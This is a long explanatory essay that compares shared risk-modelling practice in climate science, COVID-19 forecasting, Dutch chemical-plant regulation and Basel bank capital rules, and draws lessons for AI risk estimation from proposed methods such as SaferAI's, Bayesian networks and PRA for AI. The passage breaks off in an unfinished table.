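CMIP's highest-emission scenario shows how easily people misunderstand a common reference case. The scenario, called RCP8.5 in CMIP's fifth phase and revised as SSP5-8.5 in the sixth, assumed a huge expansion of coal. Its designers meant it to represent the high end of emissions without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely future.

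Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider emissions that high implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly than the scenario assumed. On May 16, 2026, President Trump declared that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had made no such admission. A scenario gives the warming that would follow if emissions took a certain path, and that result can be correct even if emissions never take the path.

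Critics of RCP8.5 have a point about how researchers used it. Specialists can also blur the distinction between scenario results and forecasts. In September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described results for the new scenarios as "forecasts" in a *New York Times* opinion piece. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of RCP8.5, objected to the word.

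ScenarioMIP assigns no probabilities to its scenarios because, as Van Vuuren and colleagues explain, this would require subjective judgments on which researchers do not agree. They say only that every scenario should be plausible and that they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in the middle. This plausibility is conditional, since the scenarios assume that climate change does not harm the economy or alter emissions.

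AI regulators could not leave probabilities out entirely, because an estimate of expected harm needs a frequency, but they could ask for the frequency separately from the rest of the estimate. They should also say whether each reference scenario is a typical case or a stress test. Otherwise readers will probably treat the worst scenario as a prediction and may dismiss the whole exercise when it does not happen.

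### CMIP7 and its scenarios in 2026

The seventh phase has seven scenarios named for their emissions, such as "High", "Medium" and "Very Low". Medium assumes that governments keep the policies they had in 2025. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that Medium leads to 2.9°C of warming in 2100, with a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Across all seven scenarios, warming in 2100 ranges from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set.

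The range is narrower mostly because the emissions differ, not because scientists have become that much surer about the climate. The top figure of 3.3°C is a central estimate for the High scenario. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive or the carbon cycle amplifies warming more strongly than expected.

These figures came out before most of the full climate models had run the scenarios. ScenarioMIP's designers first met in June 2023 and published their final design in April 2026. Modelers received a numbered version of the emissions data the same month, so that everyone could use identical files (*Documentation for the CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions dataset*, 2026). The shared archive was ready for results on June 4 (CMIP IPO, *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups*, 2026). In early September, Hausfather wrote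 that groups were just starting the full simulations. By November 16, researchers in a European project were presenting early results that groups had submitted or were about to submit (EERIE, *All things CMIP7*, 2026).

CMIP created a "fast track" for the experiments that matter most to the IPCC, but the time to analyze the results is still short. CLIVAR, an international program on the ocean and climate, is holding a workshop to analyze the new simulations in January 2027, and gives March 15, 2027 as the deadline for research to inform the next IPCC assessment. CMIP6 was slower. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that going from the first emissions scenarios to the final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, and by then five years of the projected period had already passed.

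### A faster version for COVID-19

Epidemiologists have run the same kind of exercise in weeks. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020. In a typical round, its organizers defined four scenarios by combining high and low levels of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant. Several academic teams used their own models to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the coming months, and submitted the results in a common format.

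The organizers combined the projections by averaging the teams' probabilities. Suppose one team expects 100,000 to 200,000 cases a week and another expects 400,000 to 500,000. Averaging the ends of their ranges would give 250,000 to 350,000, which both teams consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities and gives a range from a little over 100,000 to a little under 500,000.

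Unlike CMIP's long-term projections, these projections could soon be checked against events. Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) checked them in *Nature Communications*. A projection can fail because the model is bad or because the world departs from the scenario, so they first compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks, until a new variant arrived that the organizers had not anticipated. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more consistently reliable than any single team's, and its stated ranges contained about as many of the outcomes as they should have.

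In the summer of 2021, nine teams in the hub projected how the Delta variant would spread in the United States. Shaun Truelove and colleagues (2022) found that the combined projection correctly anticipated a resurgence and its timing but substantially underestimated its size, despite drawing on nine separate models.

The hub's organizers could separate bad models from bad scenarios because they defined the scenarios using quantities that someone would later measure, such as the number of people vaccinated. Scenarios for AI misuse should also use such quantities where possible, for example by specifying the number of attempted attacks in a year instead of describing criminals as "highly motivated".

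### An intercomparison for AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among the experts at their workshop that AI risk analysis will need several risk models. They think comparing and combining models with different assumptions, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do, may be the most defensible approach. Analysts should be more confident in results the models agree on, and can learn from disagreements which assumptions matter. Agreement should still be interpreted with some caution, since climate models may agree only because they were developed from the same earlier model.

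An AI intercomparison could begin with one AI system. Every team would receive the same file, which would describe the exact version of the AI model, the tools it can use, its safeguards, its test results and how the developer obtained them. The file would also specify a release condition, such as public access through the developer's own servers. Each team would then build its own risk model and run a short list of experiments on one or two fixed scenarios, such as the attacks on water utilities used earlier:

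1. Estimate the harm from similar attacks in a past year, before capable AI models were available, and compare it with the record. Jackson and colleagues caution that sources differ widely on the damage from past attacks, so this could only catch large errors.
2. Assume that the AI system performs every technical step as well as a leading human expert. Like the quadrupling of carbon dioxide, this is a deliberately extreme case that would show how each risk model responds.
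3. Estimate the harm from the system as described, using a fixed number of attempts.
4. Repeat the third experiment with the team's own estimate of the number of attempts.
5. Repeat the fourth experiment as if the developer had released the model's weights.

The common output format is as important as the experiments. Jackson and colleagues describe two leading approaches, one based on chains of events and the other on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other. The internal parts of the two approaches do not match neatly, but a team using either could report the number of attempts, the chance of success, the harm per success and the harm per year, with a range for each. Teams should also report how they treat connections between steps. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, and a team that ignores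 this could get a very different total from one that accounts for it.

The table shows invented results for three teams in the third and fourth experiments.

| Team | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm with 50 attempts a year | Team's own estimate of attempts | Expected harm with that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $30 million | $30 million | 50 | $30 million |
| B | 3% | $30 million | $45 million | 40 | $36 million |
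| C | 2% | $90 million | $90 million | 200 | $360 million |

In the fourth experiment, Team C's estimate is 12 times Team A's because Team C estimates 3 times as much damage from an outage and 4 times as many attempts. The two teams agree on the chance of success, but a regulator who saw only the final column might think they disagreed about how much the AI system helps attackers. The shared expert panel suggested earlier could work on the estimates of both damage and attempts.

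The organizers would need perhaps six or more teams, and should keep each team's results secret until all had submitted. Each team should list the databases, outside experts and language models it used. If five of six teams took their damage figures from the same insurance report, readers should count those figures as one source.

Such an exercise would mainly show how much an estimate depends on the analyst, and could not show whether the estimates were right. If it covered only one AI system, it would also reveal little about whether the risk models can distinguish a dangerous system from a safer one, although the fifth experiment would partially test this. A later round should therefore include a second system. Each round would have to finish within weeks, as the COVID-19 hub's did, for the results to arrive before developers had replaced the systems.

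It is unclear whether anyone has run a full exercise of this kind, but government institutes have tried something similar for AI tests. In November 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes published a pilot in which testers in several countries evaluated the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to learn how to make their results comparable. They tested general knowledge, errors in summarizing supplied information, and performance in different languages. They did not have to estimate how many people would misuse the model or how much harm those people would do.

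## Prescribing the whole calculation: chemical plants and banks

A risk estimate for a chemical plant can decide whether a town may build houses nearby, and a bank's estimate of its own risks determines how much capital it must hold. Unlike disagreement between climate models, disagreement between these estimates can cause legal problems. When authorities in both fields gave several analysts the same case, the answers differed too much for anyone to apply a legal limit fairly. The Dutch government responded by prescribing the software and most of the numbers for chemical plants. Bank supervisors let banks keep their own models but limited how low the results could go.

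### One ammonia plant, seven analyses

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the first of two comparisons for chemical plants between 1988 and 1990. Eleven teams assessed the same ammonia store. According to project records in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the aim was to measure the uncertainties and find their sources. Part of the design separated the effect of the analyst from the effect of the method. According to CORDIS, one team planned to run the SAFETI software package twice, first quickly with default settings and then in detail, while the Dutch environment ministry did its own quick run. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the final results differed very widely but that the organizers could not analyze the causes in enough detail.

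The Centre tried again from 1998 to 2001 with Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams of regulators, consultants and researchers analyzed another ammonia plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 metric tons, ten smaller pressurized tanks, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question the staff. Each team looked for hazards and calculated the risk in its own way. The teams also assessed a common list of accidents, and later recalculated the frequencies using the same site data.

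Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest.

| Accident | First estimates | After the teams agreed on site data |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe near a pressurized tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 615 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
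| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes had trivial causes. For the 10-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 meters, and one team thought the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Lauridsen and colleagues say that most of the ranges shrank to one or two orders of magnitude once the teams shared such details.

The exceptions were the truck's unloading arm and its tank. For the arm, one team had included accidents such as the truck driving off while still connected. No general failure data covered these accidents, so the team guessed, and its guesses dominated its estimate. Excluding that estimate would make the results look more consistent, but it would also leave out some real ways the arm can fail. The range for the tank grew because one team's estimate rose about 600-fold in the recalculation.

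The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed much more closely on which accidents were most and least likely. All six ranked the bursting truck tank as the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, without considering how likely those failures were, and ranked the same tank among the most likely.

The teams also disagreed about consequences, partly because they interpreted terms differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the concrete outer wall would contain the liquid, and one team assumed that only 40 percent of the roof would fail. For ammonia spilled from a ship onto water, the teams' assumptions about how much would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent, because scientists did not understand this process well.

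Planners mostly use such analyses to draw risk contours, which are lines on a map joining places with the same yearly chance of death for someone who is always there. Five teams produced comparable contours. The average distance from the plant to the 1-in-100,000 contour ranged from 125 to 1,310 meters across teams, and the average distance to the 1-in-a-million contour ranged from 820 to 1,676 meters. Even with error margins, a planner might not have known that the results could differ this much. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' own margins were much narrower than the spread between teams.

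Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that scientific knowledge was mostly good, and that the largest source of differences was probably how analysts defined the scenarios and simplified the inputs.

### The Dutch program and manual

Dutch law bans houses and schools inside the 1-in-a-million contour, so a small change in a calculation can be very expensive. *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2018), the official manual from the national institute for public health and the environment (RIVM), describes a Dutch test in which several consultancies applied the same standard method. Their contours could still differ by hundreds of meters, depending on the software and how each consultancy interpreted the method.

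The government therefore chose a single program, SAFETI-NL, in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008. It is a restricted version of SAFETI, the package from the first European exercise. RIVM's manual fixes the accidents that analysts must consider and how often they happen. For a storage tank there are only three: the whole contents escape at once, the contents drain in ten minutes, or the tank leaks through a 10-millimeter hole. The program then adds up the risk at each point on the map:

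risk at a point = sum of (frequency of release × probability of the weather and wind direction × probability of death at that point)

The prescribed frequency for a pressurized tank bursting is 5 in 10 million a year. Suppose the wind would carry a lethal cloud over a particular house 20 percent of the time, and the cloud would kill half the people there. The risk of being killed by a burst at that house is then 1 in 20 million a year.

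Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, reviewed the method's first five years. They found that calculations had become substantially more uniform and that companies and authorities argued less. Inspectors could open a company's input file in the same program, and sometimes found that it did not match the written report. This favorable review came from staff at RIVM, the institute that manages the method, and gave no figure for how much the calculations still varied.

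Uijt de Haag and colleagues also reported drawbacks. By 2010 about 190 organizations had a license, which required one employee to take a four-day course, but analysts performed only about 250 assessments a year. Most users therefore had little practice, and the quality of their work varied greatly. The researchers also warned that users might mistake the smaller spread in results under the prescribed method for accuracy.

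### What critics said

The harshest criticism came from a Dutch advisory body, the Hazardous Substances Council. In *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013) called the method's robustness "artificially high" because it resulted from a policy decision to fix the numbers. They studied liquefied petroleum gas filling stations, where the worst accident is a tank bursting and its contents exploding in a fireball.

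The Dutch figure for the probability of such an explosion was 40 to 140 times lower than the one British regulators used for fixed installations. Van Xanten and colleagues traced it to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. Analysts in the late 1970s then reduced the probability by a factor of at least ten without a thorough explanation, and the reduction still affected the official manual three decades later.

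The contours are very sensitive to this number. At one type of filling station, the 1-in-a-million contour was 50 meters from the point where trucks unload. If an explosion during unloading were 50 percent more likely, the contour would be at 100 meters, and if it were ten times as likely, at 190 meters. Some errors make the estimates too high. For example, the Dutch formula for deaths from heat gave a larger lethal area than two alternatives.

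Fixed frequencies also hide differences between sites, because a badly maintained site gets the same frequency as a well-maintained one. A company that inspects its tanks more often or trains its operators better usually gets no credit for it, so the method gives companies little reason to invest in prevention.

Updating the method is also slow, because every new version of the software requires a change in the law, and any change could move risk contours across existing houses. By 2013 SAFETI-NL had begun to lag behind the commercial version. The manual kept a physically incorrect rule about when gas ignites, to keep results close to earlier ones. RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology* later set out the steps for adopting new findings.

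Companies with unusual installations can propose a different model, but they must show that it is better for their case and let competitors use it. RIVM received only two such requests in five years. It rejected one for lack of information and was prepared to accept the other, a model of burning gas jets, if the company shared it. New technologies are harder to assess because the standard accident scenarios may not fit them. Uijt de Haag and colleagues recommend first checking whether the substance, process or scale is new, and modifying the method if so. An RIVM note now helps users judge when the method is unsuitable.

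Boot (2013), in *Quantifying Safety with a QRA*, argued for prescribing the method instead of the software. Boot had a commercial interest in the question because his employer, the Dutch research organization TNO, sells a rival program. But his comparison also shows why the government prescribed the software. When different programs were given the same accident frequencies and areas of lethal harm, their risk estimates still differed by around 50 percent in places, because they simplified the shape of a gas cloud differently. Boot proposed publishing every step of the method and setting default values that analysts could change if they gave a reason.

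Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, took a similar approach. *New Manual for Risk Calculations in Flanders* (Imbrechts, 2019) describes a common manual for experts who choose their own software.

The EU as a whole has been more cautious. *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe* (Christou, Gyenes and Struckl, 2011) reports that a European conference considered it too early for a single approach and recommended common scenarios and, as far as possible, common data. The *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks* now provides such scenarios for six types of substance.

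### Banks' own models

Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their assets. Capital is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators from the main financial centers agree on common standards, sets the minimum at 8 percent of "risk-weighted assets". A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 percent counts as €50 million, so the bank needs at least €4 million of capital for it.

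Under the first Basel accord, in 1988, regulators set all the weights, and a loan to a strong company had the same weight as a loan to a weak one. The Committee agreed in 1996 to let banks use their own models for trading risks, and in 2004 it extended this to loans. For loans, the Committee supplied the formula and banks supplied the inputs, mainly the probability that the borrower defaults and the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. If that share is 45 percent and the loan has two and a half years to run, the formula for companies gives these weights:

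| Bank's estimate of the yearly probability of default | Risk weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 70 percent |
| 1 percent | 92 percent |

If one bank's estimate of a company's chance of default is twice another's, the first bank needs about a third more capital for the same loan. Large companies, governments and other banks seldom default, so banks have few records to settle such disagreements.

After the financial crisis, many investors stopped trusting banks' calculations. The Basel Committee tested the calculations by giving banks identical hypothetical portfolios, and published the results in 2013. For one diversified trading portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million across banks. Some of this difference arose because supervisors had imposed extra safety margins on particular banks.

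In the exercise on loans, 32 banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. They ranked the borrowers similarly but disagreed about the level of risk, as the chemical teams had. The Committee calculated that, for the most extreme banks, this disagreement could move a capital ratio of 10 percent up to 12 percent or down to 8 percent. With the same capital, their risk-weighted assets would be a sixth lower or a quarter higher than the benchmark. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would change by less than one percentage point.

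The Committee also studied the actual assets of more than 100 banks and attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights to differences in what the banks held. The rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors, and banks had an interest in low figures.

### The output floor

In December 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but it must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with standard formulas, and its total cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard result:

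final total = the larger of (internal total) and (0.725 × standard total)

Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion for each of three banks.

| Bank | Internal total | Total after the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A | €50 billion | €72.5 billion |
| B | €65 billion | €72.5 billion |
| C | €85 billion | €85 billion |

The floor has removed a false difference if A and B hold identical loans, but it has hidden a real one if A's loans are safer. Bank A could also replace some safe loans with riskier ones of the same standard weight without needing more capital until its internal total passed €72.5 billion.

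The Committee also barred banks from assuming that a company has less than a 0.05 percent chance of defaulting in a year, and from using their own estimates of how much they would lose if a large company defaulted on a loan. It abolished internal models of operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems and is probably the closest banking parallel to AI catastrophes. Banks had used very different methods to estimate rare, huge losses from little data, so the results were hard to compare. They must now use a formula based mainly on the bank's income.

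Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds.

| Jurisdiction | The floor in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5 percent since January 2023 |
| Canada | 67.5 percent, after the regulator paused further increases in February 2025 |
| Japan | 60 percent from the end of March, rising to 72.5 percent in 2029 |
| European Union | 55 percent, rising to 72.5 percent in 2030, with concessions for some loans until the end of 2032 |
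| United Kingdom | Not yet in force, with a start at 60 percent planned for January 1, 2027, and 72.5 percent for 2030 |
| United States | No 72.5 percent floor, but the largest banks must meet the stricter of a standard calculation and a model-based one |

In July 2023, American regulators proposed their own version of the 2017 reforms. They dropped it after banks objected and were working on a replacement in early 2026. For now, two banks with identical loans and models can report different capital ratios because they are in different countries.

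### Comparing the two responses

The Dutch approach is more reproducible. Two analysts who describe a site the same way will get the same contour, whereas the floor reduces differences only among banks whose internal results are low. If Bank C's model were far too pessimistic, the floor would not change its result. But an inexperienced Dutch analyst can still describe the site badly, even when using the compulsory program.

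Neither approach guarantees accuracy. An error in a prescribed frequency affects every Dutch site. The output floor protects against overly optimistic banks' models only to the extent that the standard formulas are right.

Banks can compare many of their predictions with actual defaults each year. Chemical analysts can test only part of their calculation. HSE (2022), the British workplace safety regulator, presented an exercise in which modelers predicted how ammonia would spread in six field trials, and the organizers compared the predictions with measurements. But nobody can run enough tests to check the estimates of how often tanks burst. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, warned that comparing results with a fixed limit without describing their uncertainty becomes "a fairly arbitrary exercise".

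Banks' models are better at telling different risks apart, as long as the floor does not apply. The Dutch program distinguishes between sites with different substances, quantities and surroundings, but mostly not between careful and careless operators.

The floor also lets supervisors compare the bank's own estimate with the standard one, and a large gap gives them a reason to investigate. In the Netherlands, analysts attempted fewer site-specific assessments after the government prescribed the method, although Uijt de Haag and colleagues thought the remaining ones were better justified.

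### What AI regulators could prescribe now

AI regulators could copy parts of both approaches, but they know too little to prescribe a complete calculation.

| Quantity | Could regulators prescribe it now? |
|---|---|
| Exact definition of each scenario, baseline year, scoring of refusals | Yes, as fixed rules |
| Number of attacks and damage per attack, for crimes with reasonable records | Yes, as default values |
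| Lowest failure rate that a developer may claim for a safeguard | Yes, depending on the number of tests |
| Number of attempted attacks with engineered pathogens | Only as a range of values to try |
| How much an AI model raises an attacker's chance of success | No, only the procedure for measuring it |
| How often several safeguards fail together | No |
| Standard formula for total harm | No |

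The ammonia exercises suggest starting with definitions. If the scenario is an attack that shuts off a city's water, the regulator should say how many people must lose their supply, and for how long, for it to count. Otherwise one developer might count a two-hour interruption while another counts only interruptions that last a week.

Default values for attacks and damage would suit crimes such as ransomware, which happen often enough for analysts to roughly estimate their frequency. Each value should come with a range, a source and an expiry date, so that nobody has to search forty years of reports for its origin. Developers could use a different value if they explained why and also reported the result with the default. There is almost no record of attacks with engineered pathogens, so a single official number for them would look more certain than it is.

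Regulators could also set a minimum input, like the 0.05 percent minimum for defaults. If a safeguard stops every one of n independent test attacks, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. If that limit were the minimum, a developer whose safeguard stopped all 3,000 test attacks could not claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent. Real attackers adapt, so the true rate could be much higher, but the rule would prevent the least defensible claims.

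Regulators should not prescribe a single value for how much AI models help attackers, because it would hide differences between models, just as the Dutch frequencies hide differences between operators. They could still specify the tests for measuring this help, the participants' skill level and the time allowed. They also should not prescribe a value for how often safeguards fail together, because that depends on how each developer builds them.

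An output floor for AI would need a standard formula that was roughly right. Bank supervisors could base theirs on long records of defaults, but AI regulators have nothing similar. A simple formula based on benchmark scores would set the same minimum for a well-protected model and an unprotected one. Regulators could instead have developers run a simple common calculation alongside their own and publish both results, without making either one binding. The 2017 banking reforms similarly require banks that use internal models to disclose their standard totals as well.

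## Proposed shared methods for modeling AI risk

Regulators know too little to prescribe a full calculation of AI risk, but researchers have proposed methods that several developers could share. Three of these are detailed enough to compare. SaferAI's method estimates the yearly damage from particular kinds of attack. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes estimating the probability that AI has raised a threat above an agreed limit. Researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment have written a workbook that guides assessors through a wide range of possible harms and sorts the results into broad bands.

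### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues published SaferAI's method in December 2025. Analysts who use it take six steps:

1. They choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gives hundreds of combinations, and analysts keep a few that are realistic and representative.
2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
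3. They estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. They choose key risk indicators, usually benchmark scores, to stand in for an AI model's abilities.
5. They ask experts how each quantity would change as the scores rise.
6. They combine the answers by simulation.

The third step separates the harm that would have happened anyway from the harm that AI adds. The table shows this split for the earlier example of attacks on water utilities. All numbers in this example are invented.

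| Quantity | Without AI | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Chance of then reaching the controls | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the utility fails to contain the intruder | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Damage per success | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected harm per year | $12 million | $30 million |

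AI adds $18 million a year. Analysts estimate the number of groups separately from the attempts per group because AI might lead new criminals to try, or let existing ones work faster.

The fifth step would make the method easy to share. Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate, for example, the chance of getting into the network if this were the hardest task the AI model could reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and analysts fill in the values between. If the experts' estimates were 0.2 for task 15 and 0.3 for task 25, an AI model that got as far as task 20 would be assigned 0.25. After that, a developer only has to run the benchmark and look up the corresponding estimate. Two analysts who test the same AI model equally thoroughly should get the same estimate.

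But the lookup leaves out most of what a developer does to protect its AI model. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of an AI model's abilities, since determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. Two AI models with the same scores therefore get the same estimate even if one company vets every customer and the other releases the weights, so the method can compare the models' abilities but not their risks. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If this probability were 0.2 for the first company's model and 1 for the second's, the harm added by AI would be $3.6 million for the first and $18 million for the second.

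For the simulation, analysts fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range. For quantities such as damage, the curve's mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

A curve that runs from $10 million to $90 million and peaks at $20 million has a mean of $30 million. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Taking all the values in each round from one expert avoids mixing an optimist's numbers with a pessimist's.

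The result is a range for the average yearly harm, so it doesn't show how much harm could vary from year to year by chance. Even if it were certain that there would be 50 attempts a year, each with a 0.02 chance of success, three or more would succeed in about 8 percent of years, causing $90 million or more in harm. A regulator worried about catastrophes would want to know about those years. Murray and colleagues think the method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme losses matter a lot, and they recommend modeling such losses separately.

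### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues studied nine scenarios, ranging from phishing (sending deceptive messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure fall in between. The analysts divided each attack using the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They kept a category only if failing at it would stop the attack.

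They then compared a world without useful AI with two levels of AI ability. The first was that of the best models in October 2025, which could solve 55 percent of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark and 12.5 percent of those in BountyBench. The second was that of a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

The best AI models of 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for phishing. The hypothetical model raised it further. AI did not consistently favor weak or strong attackers. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

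In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. Language models simulating experts produced these estimates, some on the grounds that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall was a statistical effect, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those estimated for a world without AI. Suppose the original range runs from $10 million to $90 million with a peak at $20 million, and a simulated expert keeps the peak but narrows the range to between $10 million and $30 million. The mean drops from $30 million to $20 million, so AI appears to reduce the damage by a third even though the best guess hasn't changed. A shared method would need a rule to prevent this, such as requiring experts to explain any narrowing of the range.

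Human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and their estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Because of this gap, the dollar totals mean little. Even the comparisons between scenarios are tentative, since they rest almost entirely on simulated experts. The risk models also leave out any response from defenders.

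AI models have improved much since October 2025, so the estimates for the hypothetical model are probably more relevant now. This makes models harder to compare, because two rival models that can solve every task in a benchmark get identical estimates even if one is much better at real attacks. Analysts then have to find a harder benchmark and question the experts again, which can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. The choice of benchmark is already a weak point, because both of the benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used test technical hacking, but the experts also had to use them to judge how well AI could deceive people.

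### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

SaferAI's analysts use a Bayesian network for their calculations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger role for such networks, using them to estimate the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold and to account for defenses as well as attackers' abilities.

Each quantity in the network is a node with a few possible states, and arrows show which nodes influence which. For each node with incoming arrows, the analyst needs a table of the probabilities of its states, given every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. Suppose the criminals in the water example get into computer networks by phishing.

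| AI model's messages | Utility's email filter | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strong | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | Weak | 0.25 |
| Expert | Strong | 0.2 |
| Expert | Weak | 0.5 |

If the analyst first treats all four combinations as equally likely, the overall chance is the average of their four chances, 0.25, as in the earlier calculation. If tests then show that the AI model writes expert messages, only the last two rows still apply, and the chance rises to 0.35. If every utility then installed a strong filter, the chance would fall to 0.2. The analyst can also reason backward from outcome to cause. Before the tests, news of a break-in would have raised the probability that the messages were expert from 0.5 to 0.7.

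The last node is the threshold, such as whether AI has let attackers outpace the utilities' defenses. Suppose the analyst thinks this is 65 percent likely if the messages are expert and the filters weak, and 5 percent otherwise. The probability of having crossed the threshold then rises from 20 percent before the tests to 35 percent after them.

Separate nodes for defenses are valuable because AI can help defenders as well as attackers. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54 percent of phishing messages from an automated AI system, about the same rate as for messages from human experts, compared with 12 percent of ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, an AI model detected 97 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. An analyst who entered only the click rates into a risk model would overstate how much AI had changed the risk, at least where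 utilities use AI filters.

Several developers could share one Bayesian network and enter their own test results. The network could include a node for how a company releases its model, which would let analysts distinguish a vetted service from open weights. But someone has to fill in each node's table of conditional probabilities, and these tables grow quickly. A node that depends on five others with two states each needs 32 rows, and one that depends on ten others with four states each needs more than a million.

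Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent how attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. Analysts can get around this by repeating the network for successive periods, but this requires many more numbers. The phishing network that Jackson and colleagues present is only an illustration. They found plenty of scattered information about phishing but no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. SaferAI's lookup is one attempt at this, so the two proposals could work together.

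### PRA for AI

Both methods require analysts to have already thought of the scenario. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) consider this a serious weakness of current practice, in which assessors mostly test for familiar dangers. Their framework, PRA for AI, begins with a systematic search for hazards.

Assessors work through a taxonomy of the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (what it has access to and can do), and the parts of society it could affect. They consider what could happen if the system is very good at something and if it is bad at it. In the water example, they might find a hazard that involves no criminals, such as a utility letting an AI agent run its pumps and the agent shutting off the supply by mistake.

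For each hazard, assessors trace how a feature of the system, such as skill at writing phishing messages, could lead to harm. They also work backward from a harm, such as a hospital without water, to what could have made it possible, and look for ways the harm could spread.

They then estimate likelihood and severity. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula for likelihood is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

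Suppose the assessor is certain that the AI model has the necessary skills and that criminals will misuse them. If they make 50 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one shutdown that year is 64 percent, so this is also the likelihood of harm. The assessor reports the band that contains this figure, not the figure itself. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because there are no accident records from which to calculate exact probabilities. The likelihood and severity bands form a matrix with ten levels of risk, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. The workbook combines the results for all the hazards into a report card, alongside a record of the evidence and assumptions.

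If each band covers a factor of ten, chances of 15 and 90 percent get the same rating, while chances of 9 and 11 percent get different ones. The report card is therefore more useful for identifying which of one system's hazards deserve attention than for ranking two similar systems.

PRA for AI has the widest coverage of the three methods, but it also leaves the most to the assessor's judgment. Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming. Two developers could also fill in the same workbook very differently, just as analyses of the same ammonia plant differed widely when each team chose its own assumptions.

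### One scenario, three answers

Suppose three developers have identical AI systems and the same beliefs about attacks on water utilities, but each uses a different method.

| Method | Reported result |
|---|---|
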